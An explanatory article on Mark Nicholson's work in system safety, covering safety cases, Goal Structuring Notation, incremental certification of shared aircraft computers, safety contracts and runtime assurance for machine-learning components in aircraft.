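# Mark Nicholson on safety cases and structured safety arguments

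## Mark Nicholson, safety cases and Goal Structuring Notation

Mark Nicholson is a Reader (the rank just below professor) in System Safety at the University of York. System safety is the branch of engineering that tries to prevent accidents in technologies such as aircraft, cars and medical devices. Much of Nicholson's work concerns the safety case, a documented, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Since 2000 he has written, nearly always with co-authors, about safety cases for computers that several aircraft functions share and, more recently, about the safety of machine learning.

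Nicholson came to safety from research on real-time systems. His University of York staff page, *Dr Mark Nicholson*, lists a first degree in economics and statistics, a master's in operations research and a York doctorate on allocating tasks in hard real-time systems. In these systems a late answer counts as a failure, so engineers have to divide tasks among processors in a way that lets every task meet its deadline. Nicholson worked on that problem as a research associate from 1991 to 1997, then moved to a post that combined European research projects with teaching. *Mark Nicholson 0001*, dblp's bibliography of his computer science papers, lists nine works, eight of them with co-authors. The earliest is a 1993 article with N. Zhang and Alan Burns on the longest time a program can take on a pipelined processor. By 2003 the subject is safety contracts for aircraft electronics.

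Much of the rest of the record concerns teaching. The University of York lists five days of professional teaching for Airbus in November 2012 and a series of courses for BAE, the British aerospace and defence company, up to June 2013. From 2012 Nicholson also developed master's programmes in automotive safety and, in China, railway safety. The university has announced a conference tutorial by Richard Hawkins, Ibrahim Habli and Nicholson on assuring machine learning in autonomous systems. *Is Healthcare AI Safe?* (2025), the Yorkshire Philosophical Society's notice for a public lecture that November, gives his post as Reader. For an earlier talk, the society described him as a director of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional body, and said he taught digital and AI safety to clinicians.

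### From compliance to argument

Under a prescriptive standard, the regulator decides in advance what makes a product safe enough, and the developer shows that the product meets each requirement. In a paper for car and aircraft engineers, Nicholson's York colleague Tim Kelly (2003) wrote that responsibility in Europe had moved back to developers and operators, who now had to present a reasoned argument, in a safety case, that their systems were acceptably safe.

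Accidents drove the adoption of safety cases. Kelly (2011), in *Introduction to Safety Cases*, names the Windscale nuclear accident of the late 1950s, the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster and the Clapham rail crash. These industries already had safety standards, but they were often prescriptive codes. Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson (2024), in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments*, note that engineers commonly trace the safety case to the findings of the Piper Alpha inquiry in 1990.

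Compliance with standards is more useful for old technologies with familiar failures than for new ones, because the standards then incorporate lessons from past accidents. In *Skills for Assuring the Safe Adoption of Emerging Technology*, an undated discussion paper, Osborne and Nicholson argue that safety assurance has relied on measuring conformity with standards since software entered safety-critical systems in the 1990s. They consider the existing standards "no longer relevant" for robots and machine learning, and favour a goal-based approach in which developers produce their own arguments and evidence. They base this strong claim on a review of literature on skills and regulation, and do not test any particular standard against a particular system.

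A safety case needs both an argument and evidence. Suppose a manufacturer builds a bedside pump that delivers morphine to hospital patients. If it gave the regulator 4,000 pages of test results with no argument, the regulator would not know which danger each test was about or why the tests were enough. If it instead argued that the pump is safe because the cut-off always works, but included no test of the cut-off, the argument would be unfounded.

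### The notation

For years authors wrote safety arguments as ordinary prose, and reviewers struggled to pick out the claims. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a diagram notation that breaks a top claim into smaller claims until each rests on named evidence. Nicholson uses GSN but did not invent it; Kelly, John McDermid, Stephen Wilson and others at York did. The group that developed the notation lists Nicholson among its affiliates, under teaching and scholarship, on its University of York page, *High Integrity Systems Research Group*.

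The University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, a case study for Britain's national assessment of research, describes how a project called ASAM (A Safety Argument Manager) tried in the early 1990s to apply the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of argument directly to industrial safety cases. Toulmin held that practical reasoning has more parts than premises and a conclusion. Someone makes a claim and offers data for it. A warrant justifies the step from data to claim, and backing supports the warrant. A qualifier such as "probably" limits the claim's strength, and a rebuttal names the exceptions. For example, someone might claim that a man is a British subject because he was born in Bermuda. The warrant is that people born there generally are British subjects, and the backing is the law on nationality. The rebuttal names exceptions, such as when both parents were foreigners.

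Engineers found this insufficient because they wanted to present reasoning at several levels of detail, so that a reader could understand the main argument before its details. The York group therefore combined Toulmin's ideas with goal-based requirements engineering, a way of specifying software by splitting large goals into smaller ones. Early industrial users, including Rolls-Royce, had promising results but drew their diagrams inconsistently. Kelly's doctoral thesis supplied the missing definitions and a step-by-step method. York's reference list dates the thesis to 1999 (its text has 1998). The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) gives 1988, which is a misprint, since Kelly became a research student at York in 1994.

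The notation has six main elements. Here they are with entries for the invented morphine pump.

| Element | Symbol | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim, as a full sentence | "The pump is acceptably safe for adults on a hospital ward" |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning between a goal and the goals beneath it | "Argument over each hazard on the list" |
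| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | "Dose cut-off test report" |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Information that fixes scope or meaning | "Hazard list, issue 3" |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported | "Only trained nurses set the dose" |
| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for a claim or a strategy | "Arguing hazard by hazard is accepted practice" |

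Arrows with solid heads mean "supported by", and arrows with hollow heads mean "in the context of". No goal may support itself, even indirectly. A context or an assumption applies to the whole argument below the point where the author attaches it, while a justification applies only to the element it is attached to. A hollow diamond under a goal marks a line of argument that the author has not yet developed.

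Toulmin's parts are still recognisable in GSN. A goal is a claim, a solution points to data, a strategy acts roughly as a warrant, and a justification can give it backing. Core GSN has no symbol for "probably" or for a rebuttal, which is a curious loss in a notation for arguing about risk. The working group made some provision for counter-argument in the 2021 edition. It also states explicitly that drawing an argument in GSN does not make the argument true. The diagram does help a reviewer point to a single arrow and ask why anybody should believe it.

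### How true evidence can support a false claim

The complete argument for the pump is small. At the top stands the goal that the pump is acceptably safe for adults on a hospital ward. The strategy is to argue over each hazard on the list, and the list has two entries, so there are two sub-goals:

- The pump keeps the risk of a morphine overdose acceptably low. The solution is the dose cut-off test report. In 1,000 trials, testers programmed an excessive dose and the cut-off stopped the flow every time.
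- The pump keeps the risk of air entering the bloodstream acceptably low. The solution is a report on the bubble detector, which caught every bubble that testers injected into the line.

Assume that both reports are accurate. The top goal can still be false, and it can fail at two different levels.

One gap lies between the evidence and the sub-goals. Suppose the cut-off fails at random once in every 1,000 demands. The probability that it passes 1,000 independent trials is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. If it does pass, a hospital group whose pumps call on the cut-off 10,000 times a year should still expect around ten overdoses a year. The other gap lies between the sub-goals and the top goal. The argument has no sub-goal for infection, so a pump that never overdoses anyone and never lets air through may still infect a patient through a contaminated connector.

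This makes the argument inductive, which means that true premises make the conclusion only probable, whereas in a deductive argument they would guarantee it. In their 2011 paper *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues observe that safety cases can contain both kinds of argument but that inductive arguments typically dominate.

Adding an assumption that the hazard list is complete strengthens the step from the sub-goals to the top goal in the pump argument, but it moves the doubt into the assumption. Hawkins and colleagues' own example, a hypothetical insulin pump, illustrates this. They divide infusions into those the patient commanded and those the patient did not, which looks like a tautology that covers every case. Yet some insulin pumps take instructions over Bluetooth, so an attacker could send the command. Unless the definitions specify which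 category that infusion belongs to, the division can be logically complete and the argument can still miss the danger.

### The confidence argument

Every goal in the morphine pump argument is about the pump. Real safety cases usually also cover questions such as whether the testers followed the procedure or whether the flow meter was accurate, all in the same diagram. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the only test for including an item often seemed to be whether it could have any bearing on safety. As a result, arguments grew large and rambling, authors left out necessary steps without noticing, and reviewers had trouble finding the weak points.

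Their remedy was to write two separate arguments. The safety argument may contain only claims about the system, and each claim must have a place in the causal chain that leads to a hazard. The confidence argument gives the reasons to trust the safety argument's steps and evidence. The two are connected at what the paper calls assurance claim points, shown as small black rectangles on the arrows of the GSN diagram.

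On the morphine pump, one such point sits on the link between the top goal and its strategy, where the confidence argument has to show why dealing with the listed hazards is enough to make the pump safe. Another sits on the link to the hazard list, where the argument has to cover who compiled the list, by what method, and whether it was for this pump or an earlier model. A third sits on the link to the dose cut-off report. The report must be appropriate, meaning that 1,000 trials of this type bear on the claim, and trustworthy, meaning that the testers followed the procedure, used the software version now on sale and recorded the results correctly. Hawkins and colleagues remark that trustworthiness is generally easier to argue, which is a good reason to keep the two apart, since readers can otherwise mistake an impeccable report on the wrong test for strong evidence.

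At each point, whoever writes the argument must give grounds for believing the step, identify the remaining gaps in knowledge ("assurance deficits" in the paper), and show that those gaps are tolerable. A gap is tolerable if contrary evidence is unlikely to exist, or if the rest of the safety argument hardly depends on it. In the insulin pump example, a word processor might have corrupted the design document. The authors accept that gap because nobody has reported such faults in the program and because tests of the finished pump would expose an error in the document. They also accept the possibility that patients alter their pumps, partly because there are no reports of tampering. That reason is weaker, because a lack of reports is little evidence unless somebody was in a position to notice and report tampering. The argument depends more on the pump's own consistency checks.

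Where a gap is too large, the developer can change the design, restrict the pump's use, add an independent source of evidence to the safety argument, or gather more evidence for the confidence argument. In the morphine example, running 5,000 trials instead of 1,000 would reduce the chance that a cut-off that fails once in 1,000 demands passes every trial from 37 per cent to less than 1 per cent. No number of trials brings that chance to zero, so somebody must decide when to stop. Hawkins and colleagues would match the effort to the risk the gap poses, and they leave the estimate of that risk to expert judgement. They also advise checking the whole case for weaknesses that several lines of argument share. If one faulty test bench produced both of the morphine pump's reports, two apparently separate pieces of evidence could fail together.

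The separation has a drawback in large safety cases, which contain so many steps that arguing confidence in each may be impractical. The authors suggest that such cases give priority to the steps that do most to reduce risk. They report "preliminary experience" of clearer and smaller safety arguments but give no measurements. The case for the method rests mainly on its logic, which is sound as far as it goes, because "the pump stops at the dose limit" and "the testers used the right software" are different kinds of claim, and a reviewer needs different knowledge to judge them.

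Nicholson has built on this division in work with Hawkins and Jane Fenn that uses three arguments, following 2021 guidance from the Safety-Critical Systems Club. The risk argument corresponds to the safety argument described above, the confidence argument keeps its role, and a conformance argument shows that the system meets a standard or regulation. Compliance is therefore part of the safety case but does not replace the claim that the risk is acceptable.

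They add a way to argue for safety after delivery. The claim that an insulin pump is safe for "routine use" holds only while people use it routinely, and the designer cannot supply evidence of that in advance. So they mark such places in the diagram as operational claim points, and the operator supplies a separate argument for each one. This argument relies on written procedures and audits in hospitals, and on training and check-ups at home, every three months for children and newly diagnosed patients and every twelve for established ones.

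In a later paper, *Practical Examples of a New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Cases*, Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson (2025) tried the idea on a safety case that other researchers had written for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. They look at a block that absorbs the energy of the particle beam and must cool down between experiments. They imagine that operators at first keep to a minimum waiting time, then find through monitoring that experiments are starting too early, perhaps because experienced staff have grown complacent or because the original cooling calculation was wrong. The remedy might be an automatic control that measures the block's temperature, which would remove the human task and, with it, the operational claim point. They had no access to CERN's procedures and present these events as speculation. The exercise shows that the notation can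 record this kind of change, but they have not yet tested whether such a diagram would help operators make safer decisions.

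## A safety case for a shared aircraft computer that keeps changing

An airliner stays in service for 20 to 30 years. In that time engineers correct its software, add functions and replace discontinued processors, and any of these changes can undermine a safety case that was sound when the aircraft entered service. In November 2000 Nicholson and his York colleagues Philippa Conmy, Iain Bate and John McDermid proposed a way to keep such a case valid without rewriting it after each change, in *Generating and Maintaining a Safety Argument for Integrated Modular Systems*.

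Airliners of that generation had federated computers, with each major function running in its own hardware unit. Regulators could assess each unit more or less separately. But the software depended closely on its hardware, so a small change of function or an obsolete chip could require a lot of new safety work. Manufacturers sometimes saved up changes for one large mid-life update. By then engineers had often lost so much knowledge of the design that they wrote a new safety case instead of revising the old one.

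An integrated modular system (IMS), which aviation engineers usually call integrated modular avionics, runs several applications on one processor. The paper's model is a design that follows ARINC 653, an industry standard for such computers. Software partitions replace what used to be separate boxes. Each partition has its own area of memory and its own time slots, and the processor serves the partitions in a fixed rotation. An application stuck in an endless loop therefore uses up only its own slot, and the next one still runs. Applications reach the operating system only through a defined set of calls, the application programming interface (API), and a further layer separates the operating system from the hardware. Because of the rotation, an application may have to wait while the others run, which makes the timing of its results less regular.

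Sharing also removes the physical separation that regulators had relied on. The 1996 edition of ARP 4754, an industry guideline for developing aircraft systems, had a section on modifications but still reflected the practice of certifying one system at a time. If ten applications shared a computer and each needed one change a year, re-approving all ten after every change would mean examining a hundred application safety cases a year. Bate and Kelly later argued similarly, in *Architectural considerations in the certification of modular systems*, that developers who write one undivided safety case for a fixed configuration need a new case for every other configuration, and so lose the flexibility that the shared computer was meant to give them.

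The York group's answer was incremental certification, which means approving a changed system by re-examining only the parts of the safety case that the change affects. Nicholson and colleagues give no cost figures, but they expect full re-approval to be "prohibitively expensive", and the ten-application example suggests why.

### The baseline argument

Incremental certification needs a starting point, so the authors drew the skeleton of a GSN argument for the system as it first enters service. The top goal is "IMS is acceptably safe". The main goals beneath it cover these subjects:

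- The IMS in use
- Total loss of the IMS
- Credible failure modes, which divide into:
  - infrastructure errors (initialisation and configuration)
  - protection mechanisms (communications, memory partitioning, and time partitioning and scheduling)
  - error recovery or close-down

The diagram also has a goal for incremental updates. To meet it, the designers must show before the aircraft flies that they have an acceptable procedure for each kind of change they expect. The authors call this procedure a certification roadmap. Including it in a safety case is unusual because the regulator then approves, at the outset, a claim that the system can be changed safely.

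Most of the boxes contain a topic, such as "Initialisation", instead of a claim that could be true or false, as GSN requires. That is tolerable in a skeleton, but a real safety case would have to replace "Initialisation" with something like "the IMS always starts in a safe state" before anyone could judge whether a change had undermined that claim.

The most useful feature of the argument is that it separates the platform (the processors, the operating system and the services they provide) from the applications. If the platform has its own safety argument, engineers can correct the operating system without revising the applications' arguments, as long as the correction does not affect the applications. Likewise, they can change one application without revising the platform's argument, as long as the change does not affect the platform. Engineers can argue about the two separately only if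 they have built a platform whose failures do not spread to the applications.

### Tracing a change

Nicholson and colleagues distinguish eight kinds of change:

1. A change to an application, with effects inside one partition
2. A change to an application, with effects that cross partition boundaries
3. A new application, with effects inside one partition
4. A new application, with effects that cross partition boundaries
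5. A change or addition that requires new partition boundaries
6. A change to the hardware platform
7. A change to how the API works internally
8. A change to the operating system

An effect stays inside a partition if it alters no function or resource that something outside depends on. Moving an application to another computing module, for example, has an effect that crosses the boundary. The authors remark, while discussing timing, that changes further down the list take more effort to justify. This can only be a rough guide, because a new application that stays inside its partition (kind 3) could easily cause less trouble than a change that crosses boundaries (kind 2), and the authors say that some operating-system corrections do not affect the applications at all.

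The engineers first confirm that a modified application meets the required level of development rigour and uses the API correctly. They then look for effects on function, timing and the safety argument. Next, they choose the roadmap for that kind of change and carry it out. This involves checking the assumptions in the safety case, loading the new software by an approved process, updating the master record of what is installed, and testing that the change has not affected applications it should leave alone. If the aircraft flies differently or its systems behave differently after a failure, the roadmap also requires the engineers to show that the crew will know about it.

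The search for a change's effects starts inside the changed partition, then moves to other partitions, other modules and other cabinets of equipment. It ends when every remaining effect is benign or can spread no further. Some effects challenge the safety case directly, as when new code makes an old test report irrelevant. Others make one of its assumptions false. For example, a safety case might assume that the shared infrastructure fails with a probability below one in a billion, and a modification could make that figure wrong without changing any of the reports that rely on it.

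Kelly and McDermid describe this tracing in more detail in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*. In the damage phase, the engineer follows a challenge up from the evidence to the claims that depend on it. In the recovery phase, the engineer starts with the highest damaged claim and repairs the argument downwards. A repair can cause further damage, so the two phases may have to alternate several times. Kelly and McDermid also cover challenges that arise without a design change. In their example, a warning buzzer in a train cab sounds so often that drivers learn to cancel it without thinking. The safety case's assumption that drivers would respond is then wrong, even though the equipment has not changed.

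### Logical equivalence and the timing example

A changed system always needs some new evidence, so the authors need a way to tell when the old approval still covers it. They call the old and new safety arguments logically equivalent when the claims still hold in the same structure, even though the reports supporting them differ. The regulator in effect approves a family of systems, and each new version must be shown to have "acceptably similar" properties to belong to it.

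The paper illustrates this with timing. The goal for time partitioning and scheduling has two sub-goals, one stating that the platform meets its timing requirements and the other that all the applications meet theirs. If a supplier modifies one application and follows the API's rules, the platform's timing goal is unaffected, but the applications' goal is now in doubt because the modified program may have new timing requirements and may take longer to run. To support that goal again, the engineers supply evidence that the new requirements are correct and that the new schedule meets them. They don't have to re-examine applications whose response times have not changed. If an application now responds more slowly but still meets its deadline, the paper treats the effect as benign.

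How often this works depends on how much slack the designers left. Imagine that function A, on one processor, sends a message to function B, on another, and that B must not start before the message arrives. One method of scheduling, which the authors credit to Sun and Liu, starts B at the latest moment at which the message could arrive. Any change to A's worst case then moves B, and the engineers have to analyse the whole system again. Bate had proposed starting B somewhat later than that. With invented numbers, suppose that B starts at 10 milliseconds (ms), so the message is due by then:

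| Latest arrival of A's message | Slack before B starts | Timing analysis required |
|---|---|---|
| 7 ms (original system) | 3 ms | Already complete |
| 9 ms (after one change) | 1 ms | A's processor only |
| 11 ms (after another change) | None: the message can be 1 ms late | The whole system |

At 9 ms, the evidence about A is new, but B's schedule is the same and the argument still holds. At 11 ms, B might start work on old data, so the claim that the applications meet their timing requirements is no longer supported. In Sun and Liu's scheme, B would have started at 7 ms in the original system, so even the first change would have required analysing everything again. The slack delays B, which waits until 10 ms even when the message arrives much sooner. The first change in the table used two of the three milliseconds of slack, so a later change of the same size fails. Whoever approves a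 small change therefore needs to know how much slack earlier changes have used.

Logical equivalence suits timing unusually well, because a program either meets its deadline or misses it. Other properties have no such clear limit. If a modification changes what pilots see after a failure, somebody has to decide whether the new display is "acceptably similar" to the old one, and the paper gives no test for that.

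### When one failed sub-goal is enough

One step in the method appears to be wrong. Nicholson and colleagues suppose that a modification challenges the goal about safe initialisation, which, together with the configuration goal, supports the goal about infrastructure errors. They correctly cross out the arrow between initialisation and infrastructure errors, but then state that the challenge spreads further up only if something also challenges the configuration goal.

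According to the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, when a goal in GSN needs both of its sub-goals, the author is asserting that the goal is true if both sub-goals are, and the two arrows form an "indivisible combination". The author makes no claim about what follows if only one is true. Suppose an IMS has a perfect configuration table but, after a modification, starts its applications before it switches on memory protection. The configuration goal is still true, but the infrastructure is unsafe.

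In the timing argument, for example, one sub-goal is about the platform and the other is about the applications. If a challenge spread to the overall timing goal only when both sub-goals were in doubt, an application could miss its deadlines and the overall goal would still stand because the platform was working well.

The paper's rule would be right for a kind of argument that Kelly and McDermid discuss, in which a goal has several supports and each is sufficient without the others. In their example, the shutdown system of a nuclear reactor must respond within 5 seconds. Analysis of the code gives a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests was 2.4 seconds. If engineers find a fault in the analysis tool, the tests can still support the claim, though the argument is weaker. Initialisation and configuration are not alternative supports of this kind, because a reviewer learns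 very little about one from good evidence about the other.

When a sub-goal is lost, the argument no longer gives a reason to believe the goal above it, though an engineer may investigate and find that the goal still holds. Kelly and McDermid's rules are deliberately pessimistic for this reason. They mark everything that a challenge might affect, and the engineer then decides which effects are real, preferably recording the reasons for dismissing the others. The rule in the 2000 paper would end the search too soon, which is more dangerous than marking too much. The mistake is easy to correct, and the rest of the method does not depend on the rule.

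### Boundaries between suppliers

The authors call their approach a first step. Their timing argument is incomplete and leaves out, for example, whether the system detects failures in time. They had no accepted roadmap for any of the eight kinds of change, and had not settled which kinds could avoid full re-approval. They did not say who should supply and maintain the evidence, which they considered a matter for contracts and operating procedures and outside the scope of the paper, but they insisted that incremental certification could not succeed until somebody dealt with it.

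The gap is serious because the timing argument alone needs evidence from the platform's designers, the maker of every application and the company that puts the system together. An application supplier may not know which features of its product the others rely on.

Conmy, Nicholson and McDermid (2004) address part of this problem in *Safety Assurance Contracts for Integrated Modular Avionics*, presented at a workshop in 2003. They analyse each component within the overall design to find what safety requires of it, then write a contract between that component and any other that relies on it. The contract sets out what the component guarantees and what it relies on in return. When the component changes, its developer knows which behaviour to preserve.

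Bate and Conmy built on this work in *Safe Composition of Real Time Software*. They studied L4, a very small operating system, by asking what would happen if each service failed to act, acted when it should not, acted early or late, or gave a wrong value. In one of the resulting contracts, the operating system guarantees predictable memory access times, provided that no task occupies more than 256 kilobytes of address space. An application developer with a larger task can split it, but more data then has to move between the parts.

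Writing these contracts requires reading the operating system's source code, so either the supplier must do the analysis or the customer must negotiate access. In theory, a changed component that still meets its contract should not affect the safety of the rest of the system. Bate and Conmy admit that this is hard to achieve in practice because the conditions in the contracts depend on one another in so many ways. They still expect the method to help engineers understand what a change will affect and so reduce repeated testing.

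A decade later Bate was more cautious about contracts for components that developers intend to reuse. In *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*, Graydon and Bate describe these contracts as guesses about what some future system will require. In their example, the danger of software that estimates a lorry's fuel level is easy to miss. A wrong reading could leave the driver without fuel, and some large vehicles become uncontrollable when the engine loses power. They also argue that developers cannot list every assumption their software depends on, so each new system needs its own safety analysis even when that system satisfies every condition in the contract. The objection about guessing has less force against the 2003 method, which starts from the design of a particular system, but the point about unstated assumptions still applies.

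Nicholson and the consultant engineer Alastair Faulkner later extended the idea of a boundary agreement to data. Faulkner and Nicholson (2014), in *An Assessment Framework for Data-Centric Systems*, looked for barriers that would stop data errors from spreading between connected systems. In their book *Data-Centric Safety*, Faulkner and Nicholson (2020) treat data as a component in its own right, alongside hardware and software, and manage it with what they call interface agreements. Faulkner (2020), in *Data, Data Everywhere*, cites Conmy's contracts and presents interface agreements as a more general form of them: sets of constraints that components must uphold to meet one or more requirements.

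Data needs such agreements because it moves between systems more freely than software does. In a blog post about the book, University of York's *Chronic unease* (2020), Faulkner and Nicholson observe that systems often use data that wasn't produced for them, perhaps without their designers' knowledge. Suppose an airport publishes runway lengths for printed charts, and a software company later feeds them into a program that calculates whether an aircraft can stop in time. An interface agreement could specify the units, the largest permissible error and the airport's duty to announce a temporary closure of part of the runway. Without one, the airport might make a change that is trivial for printed charts but makes the program unsafe.

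An agreement of this kind specifies what each party must keep true, which is more than the 2000 paper could offer. It does not by itself settle who pays when a party breaks it. Data may change owners many times before reaching the system that uses it, and Faulkner leaves open who would then be liable for an error.

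## Machine learning in aircraft and the evidence the standards ask for

A contract between two components depends on a description of what each component does. ARP 4754A, the 2010 edition of the industry guideline for developing civil aircraft and their systems, is weak on this point. In *Understanding safety engineering practice*, Osborne, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) compared it with seven criteria for software safety and judged that it fully met only one. A clear description of the software was among the criteria it did not fully meet. Unlike Osborne and Nicholson's discussion paper, this study tests a particular standard, although it deals with software in general and not with machine learning.

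Matt Osborne devised the method and wrote the first draft. Nicholson and Richard Hawkins supervised the work and reviewed the text, and Rob Alexander also reviewed it.

### Testing the guideline

Osborne and colleagues describe safety practice in three forms. Practice as desired is a set of objectives that should produce an acceptably safe product if engineers meet them all. Practice as required is the written process for meeting those objectives, found in published standards and each company's procedures. Practice as observed is what engineers do at work.

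Suppose engineers keep skipping a design review that the company's procedure schedules too late to change the design. A manager who compares their work only with the procedure will see disobedience and may introduce a checklist, which would only make the engineers more reliable at carrying out a useless step. The authors therefore compare each form of practice with the other two, partly because a departure from the rules can be an improvement. In their example, engineers start writing software safety requirements before their colleagues have finished the requirements for the component that will run the software. This breaks the official sequence, but it may keep the design on schedule.

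It is expensive to observe engineers for long enough to learn this. A company can interview them instead, but the authors warn that interviews reveal only practice "as disclosed", which can easily be biased.

They applied the method to safety-critical software for a UK military aircraft. To define practice as desired, the project chose the 4+1 principles of software safety, which Hawkins and Kelly set out in 2012. Under the first four, engineers must define software safety requirements that address what the software could contribute to the system's hazards, preserve the intent of those requirements as they break them into detail, ensure that the finished software satisfies them, and deal with any hazardous behaviour the design itself introduces. The "+1" is that confidence in all of this must match the risk.

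A principle is hard to audit, so the first one became seven criteria:

- A clear description of the software in the system
- A description of the operating context
- A clear description of the system
- A list of the system hazards to which software may contribute
- The specific software failures that would contribute to each hazard
- Software safety requirements that manage every such contribution
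- Requirements that are atomic (one demand each), unambiguous, detailed enough and verifiable

ARP 4754A met the criterion on operating context. It met the others partly or not at all.

The paper gives details only for the description of the software. The authors found eight documents that might reasonably contain this description. The two most obvious were a system description and a set of software design details, but they found no activity in the guideline or its companion documents that produces either. They also found that engineers following ARP 4754A evaluate candidate system architectures, but no step requires anyone to approve the final one. A diligent company would write these documents and make these decisions anyway, but a less diligent one could follow the guideline and discover late in the project that they were missing.

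None of this shows that aircraft developed under ARP 4754A are unsafe. The authors report only a small part of their study, and they accept that companion documents or a company's procedures may reasonably fill some of the gaps. Hawkins helped write both the principles and the paper, so the test measures the guideline against one school's idea of good practice, though Britain's defence standards have adopted the same principles. Part of the mismatch may be vocabulary, because the authors list a hazard log among the missing documents, while civil aviation engineers usually work from lists of failure conditions, such as loss of braking. The guideline also now has a later edition, ARP 4754B, and SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) adds information on parts that users may find unclear.

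Osborne's York doctoral thesis, *Identifying Effective Improvements to Software Safety Practice* (2024), extends the comparison to an organisation's own procedures and the observed work of its engineers. Osborne thanks Hawkins and Nicholson for their guidance. The thesis evaluates whether the method is complete, easy to use and applicable in any industry, and concludes that it is an effective way for an organisation to find what is keeping it from best practice. Whether removing those obstacles makes a product safer is a separate question that is much harder to answer by experiment.

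### Why a learned function cannot stand alone

Civil aircraft functions have two kinds of safety requirement. One is a maximum failure rate per hour of operation. The other is a development assurance level (DAL), a grade from A (most critical) to E that sets how rigorously the function must be developed.

DALs deal with design mistakes, and testing alone cannot show that the failures these cause are rare enough for aviation. For a failure that could destroy an airliner, the usual target is less than one in a billion flight hours. Engineers would need about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or 340,000 years, to be 95 per cent confident of meeting it. They therefore rely heavily on evidence about how they developed the software, such as reviews and records that trace each piece of code to a requirement.

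Machine learning fits this scheme badly. Engineers train a neural network on examples instead of writing the rules it follows, and training sets thousands or millions of numerical weights, none of which corresponds to a requirement. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) asked whether an aircraft system that contains such a component can still be safe. The four authors, from BAE Systems, York and NASA's Ames Research Center, analysed possible designs from basic principles and did not build or test any.

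The simplest design is a single channel, in which the network performs the whole function and must meet all of its safety requirements. The authors accept that this might be adequate for functions that have little effect on safety. It is unsuitable for critical functions, because in 2023 there was no broadly accepted way to establish a network's failure rate and no agreed way to show its level of assurance. The authors cite a report in which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean claimed to have determined failure rates for machine learning, but object that the explanation of the method was withheld from the public.

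Older aircraft designs offer two partial remedies. One adds a monitor that blocks bad outputs, but the aircraft loses the function when it does. The other adds a backup that keeps the function available but relies on the main component to detect its own failure. Neural networks are poor at detecting their own failures because they can be wrong with high confidence.

### Runtime assurance, step by step

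Runtime assurance combines the two remedies. A trusted monitor switches from a less trusted function to a trusted alternative when it detects a threat to safety. The monitor, the switch and the alternative form a wrapper around the less trusted function.

In a hypothetical system that lands an aircraft by camera, a neural network estimates from each image how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the runway's centreline.

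1. Sensors send their readings to the network and to the monitor.
2. The network produces its estimate.
3. The monitor checks the readings (is there enough light for the camera?) and the estimate (has the aircraft apparently jumped 50 metres sideways in a tenth of a second?).
4. If the checks pass, the autopilot uses the estimate. If any check fails, the switch hands control to a conventional function that abandons the landing and climbs away.

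A landing function like this would probably need DAL A. According to Fenn and colleagues, current rules would then impose three conditions:

- The learned function itself reaches at least DAL C.
- The monitor correctly detects every failure of the learned function, under all operating conditions.
- No failure of the learned function can make the monitor fail.

The authors think engineers could in principle protect the monitor by isolating it, for example in its own partition of a shared computer, but they doubt whether anybody can meet the other conditions.

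DAL C is less demanding than DAL A, but engineers still have to show that a network meets it, and the authors knew of no agreed way to do this. If the aircraft's designers have already lowered the grade from A to C because another system backs this one up, they also can't claim the same reduction again inside the wrapper.

Detecting every failure looks harder still. Suppose the network, at dusk, mistakes a taxiway for the runway 150 metres from it. Its estimates change smoothly and each one is plausible, so they pass the monitor's checks. To catch the mistake, the monitor needs its own measurement of the runway's position, which is the job the designers gave to the network. A satellite position accurate to 20 metres would expose the confusion with the taxiway, but it could easily miss an error of 15 metres, which would put the nosewheel on the edge of a runway 30 metres wide.

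Another option is a monitor that recognises images unlike the training data. The authors point out that many such detectors also use machine learning and so raise the same doubts. A monitor could instead check whether the aircraft is within the conditions the network was designed for, but this works only if the list of those conditions is complete. Some images also fool the network even though they resemble the training data. Detectors for these are hard to specify because the images are, by definition, unexpected.

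Giving the monitor separate sensors helps if engineers understand what makes the network perform badly. Jha, Rushby and Shankar, whose work Fenn and colleagues discuss, object that designers will surely give the main function better perception than the monitor. They propose that the monitor use the main function's inputs to build a model of the surroundings. Fenn and colleagues left assessing that design to later work.

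The wrapper also has less obvious weak points. Software usually resizes and cleans a camera image before the network processes it, and designers may be tempted to give the monitor the cleaned image too. An error in the cleaning software could then mislead both the network and the monitor, so the authors conclude that this software would need the same level of assurance as the monitor. The alternative function, climbing away, is safe once but not on every approach, because the aircraft would eventually run out of fuel.

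Fenn and colleagues see "compelling evidence" that runtime assurance works in aviation, and cite Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground. It compares the aircraft's projected path with a terrain map and pulls up if a collision is imminent, without having to assess how well the pilot is flying. The landing monitor has no comparably simple check, because the danger lies in the estimate itself. Runtime assurance is therefore most convincing where a simple monitor can detect danger without repeating the work of the function it monitors, and many uses of machine learning for perception do not meet that condition.

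### Replacing values and splitting inputs

Groß and colleagues proposed a different approach for self-driving cars. If a network is too uncertain about a quantity, the system replaces the network's estimate with a worst-case value. For example, a network might estimate that the friction coefficient between tyres and road is 0.7, which gives a braking distance of about 29 metres from 72 kilometres per hour. A worst-case value of 0.2 gives about 102 metres. A car that always used worst-case values would be very slow, so some versions of the design accept more uncertainty when the situation seems less risky.

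In aviation, a principle of fail-safe design requires margins for unforeseen adverse conditions. Fenn and colleagues object that this design trades those margins for performance. It also relies on the network's own estimate of its uncertainty, and on correctly recognising a low-risk situation, which is often the perception problem the designers started with. Fenn and colleagues consider the design unlikely to be acceptable for critical functions in its current form. A related proposal enlarges the box that a network draws around an obstacle by a mathematically derived factor, so that the box is sure to contain the whole object. This doesn't help when the network fails to detect the obstacle and draws no box.

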